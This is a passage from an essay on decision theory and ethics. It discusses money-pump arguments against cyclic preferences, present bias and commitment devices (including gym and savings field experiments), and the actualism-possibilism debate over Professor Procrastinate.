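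In 2013 Gustafsson dropped the series of offers and relied, as Davidson and colleagues first had, on the trouble Mr. S. has in making a single choice among all three contracts. Levy objects that this version depends on a principle of consistency, which forbids anyone who ever chooses X over Y to choose Y when X is available, even if there are other options. In Levy's counterexample, Maurice violates the principle when choosing a holiday, yet seems perfectly sensible.

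One could try to save the principle by treating "staying at home instead of climbing" and "staying at home instead of going to Rome" as different options. Levy agrees with Broome that we can't always redescribe options like this, because then no preferences would count as cyclic. But he thinks even a person who has to treat "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" as equivalent may see C differently when A and B are both available.

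Levy's objection doesn't easily apply to pumps in which offers come one after another. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose rationally from the whole set of options, as Maurice can, and vicious if she can't. His pump with repeated offers works on both kinds, because each choice reduces to comparing two outcomes.

Mr. S. could still include the wider set of options in each comparison. He might say that he prefers A⁻ to B, but prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". Schick suggested a reply like this. Gustafsson answers that without some limit on such descriptions, any series of choices would count as rational. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He also argues that Mr. S. shouldn't care, for its own sake, about having been able to keep A. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. knows that if he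 refuses to pay, he will take B. He will lose the free A either way, so that loss gives him no reason to prefer B to A⁻.

Some people care about more than what they finish with. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an undated blog post responding to Gustafsson's book, gives the example of someone who pays to move from one city to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first. She may have wanted the journey, though an onlooker might call her a money pump. Gustafsson can agree, since rationality surely doesn't require indifference between a tour of three cities and an afternoon at home. Once we describe what she wants correctly, her preferences may contain no cycle. An exploiter therefore has to know what his victim cares about. The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists a closely related assumption of the argument, that past trades don't affect whether the agent wants the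 next one.

### A rule against bad destinations

Mr. S. might accept that his preferences are cyclic and try to protect himself with a rule called self-regulation. An agent who follows this rule avoids, if she can, any option that might lead her, through rational choices, to an outcome she would not have picked given a direct choice among all the outcomes in the tree. Mr. S. would not pick A⁻ given a direct choice among A, A⁻, B and C, so under this rule he refuses the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. He then takes B and pays nothing.

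Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to Mr. S. whether or not he adopts the rule. If Mr. S. refuses, he ends up with B, and he prefers A⁻ to B. The rule saves him $60 only by leaving him with a post he likes less than his original post, and also less than his original post minus the $60.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed (2016, *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*) has defended self-regulation against this objection. *Money-Pump Arguments* reports two of his replies, one of which is that nobody exploits the self-regulating agent, even if the proof shows that she is irrational. Gustafsson finds this beside the point, because he wants to know whether a rational agent can have cyclic preferences, and an agent who escapes exploitation by choosing irrationally doesn't show that a rational one can.

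In his other reply, Ahmed questions how an agent should use her predictions. He suggests that, holding her later choices fixed, she should take an option that leads to something she would have chosen from all the available sequences. On this view, Mr. S. should accept B, because it is acceptable in a choice among all the sequences, and reject A⁻, because it isn't. Gustafsson objects that this rule merely restates self-regulation and so can't support it. But Gustafsson's own argument requires Mr. S. to compare only the two outcomes he could now bring about, which a defender of the rule denies he should do, so neither side gives the other an independent reason to change its mind.

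Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that works even if the agent follows the rule. John Cantwell had designed a decision tree in which the agent first picks one of three pairs: A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, C⁻ or A. If the costs are small enough, she prefers the soured option in each pair, so she always pays for something she could have had for free from another pair. Self-regulation can't help her, because every pair leads to a soured option. But the tree is a poor way to make money. If Mr. S. starts with A and ends with B⁻, the department head has had to give him a different post instead of just charging him for the one he already had.

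Gustafsson removes this defect by using chance. In one version, Mr. S. holds a ticket that will give him each of the three posts with a probability of one third. The department head asks for $1 now to leave the ticket alone. If Mr. S. refuses, the department head will offer after the draw to replace his post, for $2, with the one he prefers to it: A with C, B with A, or C with B. Mr. S. would accept any of these swaps. Refusing now therefore gives him each post with a probability of one third, minus $2. Paying now gives him the same chances minus $1, so he pays.

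He could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both times. Self-regulation doesn't stop him from paying, because the rule forbids a bad outcome only if the agent can avoid it, and both of his options lead to something worse than the free ticket.

The example assumes that Mr. S. ranks tickets by their overall chances. If he compared them draw by draw, he would think the swaps worth $2, since each one gives him a post he prefers. Gustafsson notes that two plausible principles for comparing gambles therefore conflict here, and he takes this as a separate argument against the cycle.

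### From exploitable to irrational

Rabinowicz and Gustafsson agree that these pumps work but disagree about what the pumps prove, and their joint paper leaves that question open. Rabinowicz doubts that a loss alone shows irrationality, and he supports this doubt with an example about beliefs.

According to a principle called Reflection, a person's present beliefs should match what she expects to believe later. If she supposes that tomorrow she will put the probability of H at *k*, then on that supposition she should put it at *k* today:

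P(H | P′(H) = *k*) = *k*,

where P is her probability now and P′ her probability later. Bas van Fraassen proved in 1984 that a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on anyone who violates the principle. But a person may have excellent reasons to violate it, for example if she expects someone to brainwash her.

A milder case, with Rabinowicz's numbers, goes like this. Vera is selling her house. There is one chance in five that she will sleep badly tonight, and after a bad night she would put the chance of a sale at one half. She thinks now that even after a bad night the true chance would be three quarters, because her sleep has no bearing on the buyer. A bookmaker who knows all this has three bets for her:

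- Today she can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if she sleeps badly.
- Today she can also pay $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if the sale goes through, with a full refund if she sleeps well.
- Tomorrow, if she has slept badly, she can accept $10 and promise to pay $20 if the sale goes through.

Each bet is fair by her own probabilities at the time she takes it. If she sleeps well, she loses $1. If she sleeps badly, she gains $4 on the bet about her sleep but loses $5 on the two bets about the house, whether or not it sells, so she still loses $1 overall.

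Suppose the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's bet even if Vera refuses today's. She predicts that she would take it after a bad night. By her present estimate it would cost her an average of $5, and there is one chance in five that she will face it, so she already expects to lose $1. Today's bets make that loss certain without changing its average. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive, Vera, reasoning by backward induction, will take them all.

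Vera loses money because she expects to judge badly tomorrow. Her present beliefs fit her evidence, so nobody would advise her to lower her estimate of the sale today just to protect herself. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability alone doesn't prove irrationality, and that cyclic preferences, like Vera's beliefs, might be well grounded.

Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen pointed out to Rabinowicz that Vera expects her judgement to get worse, whereas Mr. S. expects his preferences to stay the same. Rabinowicz replied with the example of a couple who share their savings. The wife prefers a blue car to a red one and a red one to a green one, and the husband prefers green to blue. For a fee each time, a dealer lets her swap their red car for a blue one, lets him swap the blue for a green one, and lets her swap the green for the red. The couple pay three fees to get their own car back, and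 they may foresee this. Yet neither has cyclic preferences, and each makes only reasonable trades.

Rabinowicz thinks a single person over time can be in the same position. Each decision belongs to the person as she is at that moment, and her rationality depends on what she believes and wants then. Being able to control her later decisions is good, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

The family example explains how sensible decisions can add up to a loss, but it fits Mr. S. badly. The dealer could not exploit the family if the husband adopted his wife's preferences, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences at every stage and still loses money. Vera's case also has an obvious fault, which lies in her beliefs after a bad night. In Mr. S.'s case, only the preferences he holds throughout could be at fault.

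Gustafsson argues that Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences are at fault for the payment, because they are the reason he can't rely on keeping A. Gustafsson therefore does not accept as an excuse that Mr. S. can't make his later self refuse C.

To conclude that the preferences themselves are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* adds two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a combination of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. Gustafsson defends the second principle on the grounds that rationality does not depend on luck, so two people with the same preferences are equally rational even if only one of them ever meets someone who exploits those preferences.

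Gustafsson claims only that cyclic preferences can put a person in a position where she is bound to violate a requirement of rationality. Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that she will ever face the series of offers in a money pump, and Derek Parfit objects that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Neither objection affects Gustafsson's argument, because he does not claim that cyclic preferences are harmful to have.

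That claim depends on the principle against knowingly paying for what one could have kept, and Rabinowicz's comparison still has some force against this principle. Vera also pays for what she could have kept, and we don't fault her present beliefs for it. Gustafsson can reply that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout his pumps. But then he needs to explain why such a loss is excusable only when the person's judgement will change.

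Johanna Thoma makes a related objection, which Gustafsson discusses in his notes. She argues that money-pump arguments combine two standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if a person should aim, at each moment, at what she then most prefers among her remaining options. Criticizing her for the whole series of choices makes sense if she should do well by her preferences over all the options she had at the start. Neither standard alone supports both the backward induction and the criticism. Gustafsson sees no reason not to adopt both standards, since they never conflict for an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational preference under risk. He thinks that anyone whose preferences make the standards conflict is irrational. A critic who accepts only one of the standards will see no such conflict.

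*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability, and with it Gustafsson's reasons for thinking that foresight leads to the loss. If options that are no longer available can matter to a choice, Mr. S. might rationally turn down C at the last offer even though he prefers it to A, because he can keep A without paying only if he would turn C down at that point.

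## Temptation: refusing a first step because your preferences will change

The woman who leaves her novel closed at eleven expects her preferences to change by midnight, whereas Mr. S. wants the same things throughout the series of offers. She is protecting her sleep from a choice that will seem right to her when she makes it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed this kind of conflict between present and later preferences in the same year that Davidson and colleagues published the story of Mr. S.

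### Strotz's two remedies

Strotz, an economist, imagines a person who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. At each moment τ, she ranks her possible plans by adding up the satisfaction from every date, after multiplying it by a weight that depends on how far away the date is:

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is what she consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives her, and λ is the weight. The weights move forward with the present.

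Someone might care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday. That reason is as strong in March as in August. But if she cares more about the champagne the closer the date is, her preference for it will strengthen as September approaches. The plan she thought best in March may then no longer be best by her own standards, even if she has learned nothing new.

Strotz proves that she is sure to confirm her earlier plans only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, meaning that she discounts the future at a constant rate. If k is 0.9 per year, 1958 counts for nine tenths as much as 1957, whether she compares them in 1956 or in 1957. With weights of any other form, she will sometimes want to revise a plan simply because time has passed.

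A person who doesn't notice that her preferences will change keeps planning to start saving next month, and Strotz calls her a spendthrift. A person who does notice has two remedies. She can precommit by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Or she can practise what Strotz calls consistent planning, which is sophisticated choice applied to changing preferences. She then rejects every plan she would abandon and chooses the best of those she would follow.

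Strotz took his epigraph from Ulysses' order to his crew to bind him, an example of precommitment. The rope lets Ulysses hear the Sirens' song and survive. Without it, the best plan he would actually follow is to plug his own ears with wax, as he does for his crew, and miss the song.

Strotz also gave everyday examples, such as his own choice to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

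### One free drink

Suppose Owen arrives at a party at eight, and the host offers him a free drink. The table shows how much he values three ways of spending the evening, before and after the first drink.

| Evening | Before the first drink | After the first drink |
|---|---|---|
| No drinks | 5 | – |
| One drink | 7 | 6 |
| Several drinks | 1 | 9 |

On its own, the drink would improve his evening from 5 to 7. But once he had drunk it, he would want several more, because he would then value continuing at 9 and stopping at 6. Accepting would therefore lead to an evening he now values at 1, so he declines. If he chose naively, he would accept, firmly intending to stop after one drink.

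Owen could do better if he could bind himself. Suppose his sister would collect him at nine, before he could order a second drink. He could then have the evening worth 7, so the arrangement is worthwhile if it reduces that value by less than 2. He might also resolve to stop and then do so, but we are assuming he can't rely on himself to do that.

Like Mr. S., Owen can have reason to refuse even if he isn't certain that he would go on drinking. If the chance that he would is *q*, accepting is worth 7 − 6*q*, so he should refuse when *q* is more than one third.

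Owen's refusal is unusually easy to defend because the drink would cause the change in his preferences. If he declines, he never wants several drinks, so at the end of the evening he has no reason to regret declining. In other cases a person's preferences change over time whatever she does, and a choice that suits her now will disappoint her later.

### Present bias and its money pump

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrated it in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people asked on the morning of 1 April would put the work off.

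They represent this bias with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. Up to a constant factor, a person in period *t* values a series of payoffs at

U = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …),

where u_t is her satisfaction in period *t*. The number δ represents ordinary discounting at a constant rate, which never makes her change her mind. The number β represents the bias. If β is 1 she has none, and if it is less than 1, she multiplies every future payoff by β and leaves the present one alone. Over a few weeks we can set δ to 1 and ignore it.

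In February, both jobs lie in the future, so she weighs them at 7β and 8β and prefers the shorter one whatever β is. On 1 April, the shorter job counts as the full 7 while the longer one still counts as 8β, so she postpones the work if β is less than seven eighths.

A person with present bias is open to a money pump. Suppose that β is 0.8 for Priya, and that she values each dollar on the day she receives or pays it. She holds a claim to $100 in 30 days. A dealer offers to swap it for a claim to $110 in 31 days, for a fee of $1. She values her own claim at 80 today and the dealer's at 88, so she pays. On day 30, the dealer offers to swap back for another $1. She now values the $100 at 100, because she would get it immediately, and the $110 at only 88, so she pays again. She ends up with her original $100, minus $2 in fees. The dealer could have charged her almost $8 for the first swap and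 almost $12 for the second.

If Priya foresees the second swap, she refuses the first, because the two fees would buy her nothing. She keeps her $100 but doesn't get the $110, the outcome she now likes best. She would pay the dealer up to $8 for a swap she couldn't reverse.

Suppose instead that Priya already holds the claim to $110, and she knows that on day 30 the dealer will offer her $100 on the spot for it. She would accept then, but today she prefers the $110, so she is willing to pay $5 now to stop the dealer from making the offer. Like Mr. S. in the Upfront Money Pump, she pays to keep something she could have kept for free by refusing a later offer, and she pays only because she predicts that she wouldn't refuse.

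Yet her payment looks like a sensible precaution, because she ends up with $105, while a naive chooser would keep the $5, accept the dealer's offer and end up with $100. Gustafsson's principle implies that knowingly paying for what one could have kept is always irrational. If so, her payment is irrational, and so is buying almost any commitment device.

A defender of the principle could make an exception for people whose preferences will change. Priya pays to protect her money from someone who will disagree with her about how to use it, much as she might pay for a lock. Mr. S. can't say the same of his payment, because his later self wants exactly what he wants. This would explain why a payment might count against cyclic preferences and still be reasonable for someone who expects to be tempted. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in disagreeing with oneself over time, as long as one takes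 the conflict into account.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin use two examples to show that taking the conflict into account can make things better or worse. A cinema will show a different film on each of the next four Saturdays, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person choosing has a β of ½.

In one example, she has to spend one of the four Saturdays writing a report and miss that week's film. The later reward for the report is the same whichever Saturday she chooses, so only the value of the missed film matters. Without present bias, she would write it on the first Saturday and miss the film worth 3.

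If she is naive, she compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week. The later loss counts for 2½, so she goes to the cinema and plans to write the report next Saturday. A week later the choice is between losing 5 now and losing 8 next week, which counts for 4, so she puts the report off again. In the third week the losses count for 8 and 6½, and she delays once more. She then has to write the report in the fourth week and miss the best film.

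If she is sophisticated, she reasons backward. She knows that in the third week she would delay, as the naive person does. Delaying in the second week would therefore mean missing the film worth 13, which counts for 6½. Missing the film worth 5 immediately is better, so she would write the report then. In the first week, she can safely go to the cinema because she knows she will do the work the following Saturday. She misses the film worth 5 instead of the one worth 13.

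In the other example, she has a coupon for one film and can't afford to pay for another. Someone without present bias would wait for the film worth 13. A naive person plans to do the same, because 13 in the future counts for 6½, which is more than 3 or 5. In the third week, however, the great film is worth 8 immediately, which is more than 6½, so she gives in and uses her coupon.

The sophisticated person predicts that she would give in during the third week. In the second week, waiting would therefore get her the film worth 8, which counts for 4, so she would choose the film worth 5 instead. In the first week, waiting would then get her only the film worth 5, which counts for 2½, so she uses her coupon on the mediocre film.

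| Person | Film she misses to write the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3, in week 1 | 13, in week 4 |
| Naive, β = ½ | 13, in week 4 | 8, in week 3 |
| Sophisticated, β = ½ | 5, in week 2 | 3, in week 1 |

The sophisticated coupon holder does worse than the naive one even by her own first-week preferences. In that week, the film the naive person eventually sees is worth 4 to her, and the film she takes herself is worth 3. She can't copy the naive person, who skips the good film in the second week only because she mistakenly believes she will hold out for the best one. The sophisticated person knows she wouldn't hold out, so she has no reason to skip the good film.

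Her reasoning runs backward from the last week to the first, as it did for Mr. S. in Rabinowicz's centipede. She can lose a lot of money this way even when the bias is small. Suppose that β is 0.9, and that a prize of $100 grows by 10 per cent a week for twenty weeks until the owner takes it. In the week before the last, she would compare each dollar of the prize with $1.10 a week later, which counts for 99 cents, so she would take the money. The same comparison then applies in each earlier week, so a sophisticated owner takes $100 at the start. A naive owner expects to wait for the full $673 but gives in one week early and takes $612.

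O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in choices of this kind the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. When the cost comes first and the reward later, she never does worse than the naive person, judged by her long-run interests. When the reward comes first, she may do better or worse. She does better if acting early keeps her from a later temptation with a large delayed cost, as Owen's second and third drinks might have.

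Foresight can also make someone with present bias work sooner than a person without it. In another example from the same paper, someone has to write an essay on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The essay is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and she gets the benefit later. Writing it means missing a sports broadcast worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday is the best day overall. But with a β of ½, if she waited until Saturday, she would put the essay off again, because writing it then would be worth ½ × 18 − 8 = 1 to her, and writing it on Sunday would be worth ½ × (18 − 13) = 2½.

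On Friday, then, her real alternatives are to write the essay now, worth ½ × 12 − 3 = 3, or to end up writing it on Sunday, worth 2½. So she turns off the basketball and starts work. She works early because she expects to have so little self-control the next day, though an observer might think she has an unusual amount of it.

### Which judgement should count

A person with present bias has different preferences at different times, so to say that the bias harms her, we must choose which preferences to judge by. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the preferences she would have in an imaginary earlier period, when she has no choice to make and weights all later periods equally. By this standard, the best film is worth 13 and the mediocre one 3, so the coupon holder who sees the mediocre film loses 10.

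They consider a more cautious standard, which counts one course of action as better than another only if the person prefers it at every point in time. They reject it because it often gives no answer. She might prefer one course of action on a hundred days and another on the one day when she faced the temptation, and then neither would count as better.

Strotz also trusted decisions about the distant future more than decisions about the next few days. He thought a person could plan their saving and spending judiciously if the plan started a couple of years from now. But he doubted that any standard could settle the conflict. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the proceeds of an estate until he dies and the next takes over. The eldest may want to tie up the money in a trust that his successor can't alter, but it isn't obvious that an outsider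 should side with the eldest.

The imaginary earlier period doesn't entirely remove this doubt. Someone who decides in February about work in April doesn't have to do any of it that day, so she may be impartial, or she may find it easy to be strict with her later self. Her judgement has more support when she makes it repeatedly, and when she still endorses it after the temptation has passed. Owen, for example, can ask himself how he usually feels the next morning about having had several drinks.

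### Who buys commitment devices

Present bias is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because nobody can observe a plan that a person silently abandons. If Alice spends most of her money this week, she may have planned to do so or she may have given in. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, explain that economists therefore look for people who give something up to restrict their own later choices. Someone whose preferences never change has no reason to do this, and a naive person sees no need to.

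*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known field test. The researchers worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals, except in emergencies, until a date or savings total the client had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so a client's only gain from opening it was the restriction and any help it gave her in saving.

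Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened the account. After a year, average savings in the group eligible for the offer, including those who declined, had grown by 411 pesos more than in the control group. This was about $8, or 81 per cent of the eligible group's average savings before the experiment. Since most clients declined the account, the gain for those who used it was presumably much larger.

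Ashraf and colleagues also asked the clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future were more likely to open the account, as expected if they knew about their bias. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the clients who opened the account knew about their bias. The account might also have helped in other ways, since the bank encouraged each client to name a purpose for the money, and people may find it harder to spend labelled money on something else.

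Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested the link between commitment and self-knowledge more directly in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2022). They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks, and repeated the question for 12 and 16 visits. The conditional offer could never pay more than the unconditional one, yet 64 per cent of members chose it for 8 visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16.

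Members randomly assigned to receive $80 only if they made 12 or more visits went 3.51 more times on average. Together with the high demand, this would normally be good evidence that people know about their weakness and can choose a suitable remedy.

But the researchers also offered members $80 for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose these contracts, and about half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose one for fewer. Nobody can sensibly want both as a remedy for the same weakness. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people value such offers inaccurately, and that some may simply tend to accept a new option that a researcher presents. They found little connection between choosing a contract and their separate measures of present bias or awareness of it.

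Other studies also suggest that people accept commitment devices for reasons besides fear of temptation. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 52.9 per cent of students took part when the researchers enrolled them by default, compared with 36.2 per cent when they had to sign up. Students' knowledge of their own weakness can't explain that difference. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people could commit in advance to waiting or making an effort for a larger reward. A model in which people use commitment to increase their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they use it to guard against a failure of will.

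Gym members did have some self-knowledge, however. If a woman expects to visit 8 times, an extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than $8 for it, she also values the way it would change her behaviour. By this measure, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 on average. Carrera and colleagues estimated the members' average β at 0.55, while the members expected to act as if it were 0.84, which means they knew they would be tempted but underestimated how much.

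Partial knowledge of this kind can be worse than none. Suppose Lena can make a deposit next week that will cost her 10 that day and bring her 11 later. She now wants to make it, but she thinks her β is 0.84, so she predicts that on the day the benefit will count for only 9.24, slightly less than the cost. She therefore signs a contract that fines her 1 immediately if she skips the deposit, which she thinks will be enough. But her β is really 0.55. On the day, the benefit counts for 6.05 and avoiding the fine adds 1, for a total of 7.05, so she skips the deposit and pays the fine. Only a fine of nearly 4 would have been enough. If she had known nothing about her bias, she would have seen no need for a contract and would have skipped the deposit without paying a fine.

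Something like this may have happened in a field experiment by the economist John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*. People on low incomes could open an account with regular instalments, choosing their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties they chose may have been too small to overcome temptation. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* reports that the defaulters lost one to two days' wages, and that a similar share of people failed to follow through in many other studies of commitment devices.

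The gym contracts also did harm on average. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, judged by members' long-run interests, those who took up the contracts lost the equivalent of $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16 visits. An earlier version of the paper attributes the harm to many members missing their target and losing the $80, and to others putting off their visits and then crowding too many into the final weeks to avoid losing it. A small payment for every visit, offered to all members, would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

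Before making these choices, some members received information about their past attendance and learned that people at their gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them more aware of their bias and less likely to choose a contract for more visits. A member who expects to miss the target even with $80 at stake has the same kind of reason to refuse the contract that Owen has to refuse the drink. The result therefore need not conflict with Strotz's theory, although he expected people who understood their weakness to look for ways to bind themselves.

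## Professor Procrastinate: may you treat your own future failure as a fact?

A gym member who turns down a contract because she expects to miss its target treats her own future failure as a fact, although nobody is stopping her from going. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person may do this when other people depend on her.

Their standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. If he declines, someone else will write a less good one. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes, because then nobody reviews the book. He is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off. Should he decline?

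Holly Smith had described a similar professor in 1978, with a student's paper in place of the book, according to Timmerman and Cohen's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). Unlike Owen, who would change his mind after his first drink, the professor in either version may believe throughout that he ought to write and still not do it.

Suppose his own review would be worth 10, someone else's 6, and no review 0. If *p* is the probability that he would write after accepting, then accepting is worth 10*p* on average and declining is worth 6. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so he should decline if he thinks he is less than 60 per cent likely to write. In general, the break-even probability is

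*p* = (value of declining − value of the worst outcome) / (value of the best outcome − value of the worst outcome).

If a missing review would ruin a young author's career, the worst outcome might count as −30. To accept, Procrastinate would then have to be 90 per cent sure that he would write the review.

Most philosophers who discuss the case assume for simplicity that he definitely would not write, so *p* is 0, and declining is worth 6 while accepting is worth 0. But anyone who does this calculation has already assumed that the professor may estimate the chance that he will write as he might estimate the chance of rain, even though whether he writes is up to him.

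### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists hold that Professor Procrastinate should compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. They say he should decline, for much the same reason that a sophisticated chooser would. Possibilists hold that he should take the first step of the best course of action open to him over the rest of his life. That course is to accept and then write the review, so they say he should accept. Both sides agree that he can write the review, but they disagree about whether this affects what he should do now, given that he won't write it.

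The best argument for actualism is that following possibilism can lead to disaster. Timmerman and Cohen imagine that without the professor's comments the student would get no job and would commit suicide. Possibilists must still say that the professor ought to agree to help, even if the comments will certainly never arrive.

Christopher Woodard makes the same point with a case in which only the agent's interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway. Woodard sees no reason to treat the professor differently just because someone else would bear the loss. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman agrees that the cases are alike, but he concludes that Smith ought to buy the ticket and board, because boarding is within her control.

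Possibilists can argue that if someone ought to do two things together, he ought to do each of them. For example, if he ought to open the window and shut the door, he ought to open the window. So if the professor ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. An actualist who tells him to decline must reject the principle or deny that he ought to accept and write. The denial is awkward, since accepting and writing is the best thing he can do and only his own character would prevent it.

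### Excuses and disasters

Possibilists object that actualism lets people use their own vices as an excuse. A diligent colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept and spend her weekends on the book, while Procrastinate may decline and keep his weekends free because he is lazy.

The objection is harder to dismiss in a more extreme case. If a murderer killed nobody today, he would choose to kill ten people tomorrow, but if he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

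Jackson and Pargetter try to soften this result by separating two questions. The professor ought to decline if the question is only whether to accept or decline, but he ought to accept and write if the question is which course to follow over the whole period. He can't do both, but he can still avoid doing anything wrong. Their explanation, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline.

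This answer keeps the judgement that the professor ought to write, but Jackson and Pargetter have to give up the principle about the window and the door. It also leaves him with two incompatible instructions, and he still needs to know which one to follow when he replies to the editor.

Possibilists reply to the worry about disasters by distinguishing what the professor ought to do without qualification, which is to accept and write, from what he ought to do given that he won't write, which is to decline. They can agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right.

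With this distinction, the two sides nearly agree about what a professor who is sure to fail should do, though they still disagree about whether he does anything wrong by declining. But the comparison with the child helps less when the professor is advising himself. The friend can say something she believes is false for its effect, whereas the professor has to decide what he really ought to do.

Possibilism can also be too lenient, because it ignores people's weaknesses and so can permit them to do nothing about them. Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and can give his spare money to charity tomorrow in either case. Both courses would be equally good if he gave the money, but he will give it only if he reads Singer tonight. Possibilists have to permit the video games, because playing them is part of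 one of the best courses open to him. Actualists say he should read Singer.

### What he can make sure of now

Douglas Portmore's view, securitism, lies between the two. On this view, a course of action counts as an option today only if the professor could secure it today. He can secure it if he could form an intention now that, together with attitudes it would be reasonable for him to have, would lead him to carry it out. Portmore adds the condition about attitudes because a person might be able to keep to a healthy dinner only by believing, absurdly, that his life depended on it. Nobody ought to acquire such a belief, so he can't secure the healthy dinner in Portmore's sense.

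Securitists give the professor different advice depending on why he wouldn't write the review. In one version of the case, he could sincerely resolve today to write it and would still fail next month. He can't secure the review, so they tell him to decline. In another version, a sincere decision today would be enough, but he is about to accept while intending not to write. Securitists then tell him to change his intention, accept and write.

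| View | He would fail whatever he resolved today | A sincere decision today would be enough, but he intends not to write |
|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | Decline, if the choice is only whether to accept; over the whole period, accept and write | The same |
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and write |

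Under securitism, the professor therefore can't escape an obligation by pointing to a bad intention that he could drop now. He can still escape it by being unreliable next month, and critics say this lets vicious people off. If the murderer can't ensure today that he will kill nobody tomorrow, securitists too have to tell him to kill one person now.

Jacob Ross raises a different problem. Suppose the most Sally can secure today is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although when the day comes she will be able to kill nobody. On Portmore's view, she ought, as of today, to kill one person in five years, but on that day it will be wrong for her to do so. Ross amends the view so that at every time she ought to do the best she can do at that time. Portmore's defenders can reply that nothing Sally does today would secure her killing nobody, so today she should treat her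 later choice like someone else's.

Timmerman and Cohen defend a hybrid view that separates the moral "ought" from a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. In the practical sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. On such a view, a professor who expects to fail ought, in the practical sense, to decline, though declining is still morally wrong. Michael McKinsey's earlier theory ranks obligations by level. The professor's primary obligation is to accept and write, and if he won't do that, his secondary obligation is to decline. If he accepts and never writes, he violates both.

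The hybrid answer resembles the mixed verdict some philosophers reach about Ulysses, and it seems right for the professor too. An editor would be glad he declined, but could still think less of him because his procrastination made declining necessary.

### Can he predict his own choice at all?

To follow the actualist's or the securitist's advice, the professor has to form an opinion about his own conduct. Some philosophers doubt that a person can do this while deciding what to do. Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction, so someone choosing among several options shouldn't assign a probability to taking any of them.

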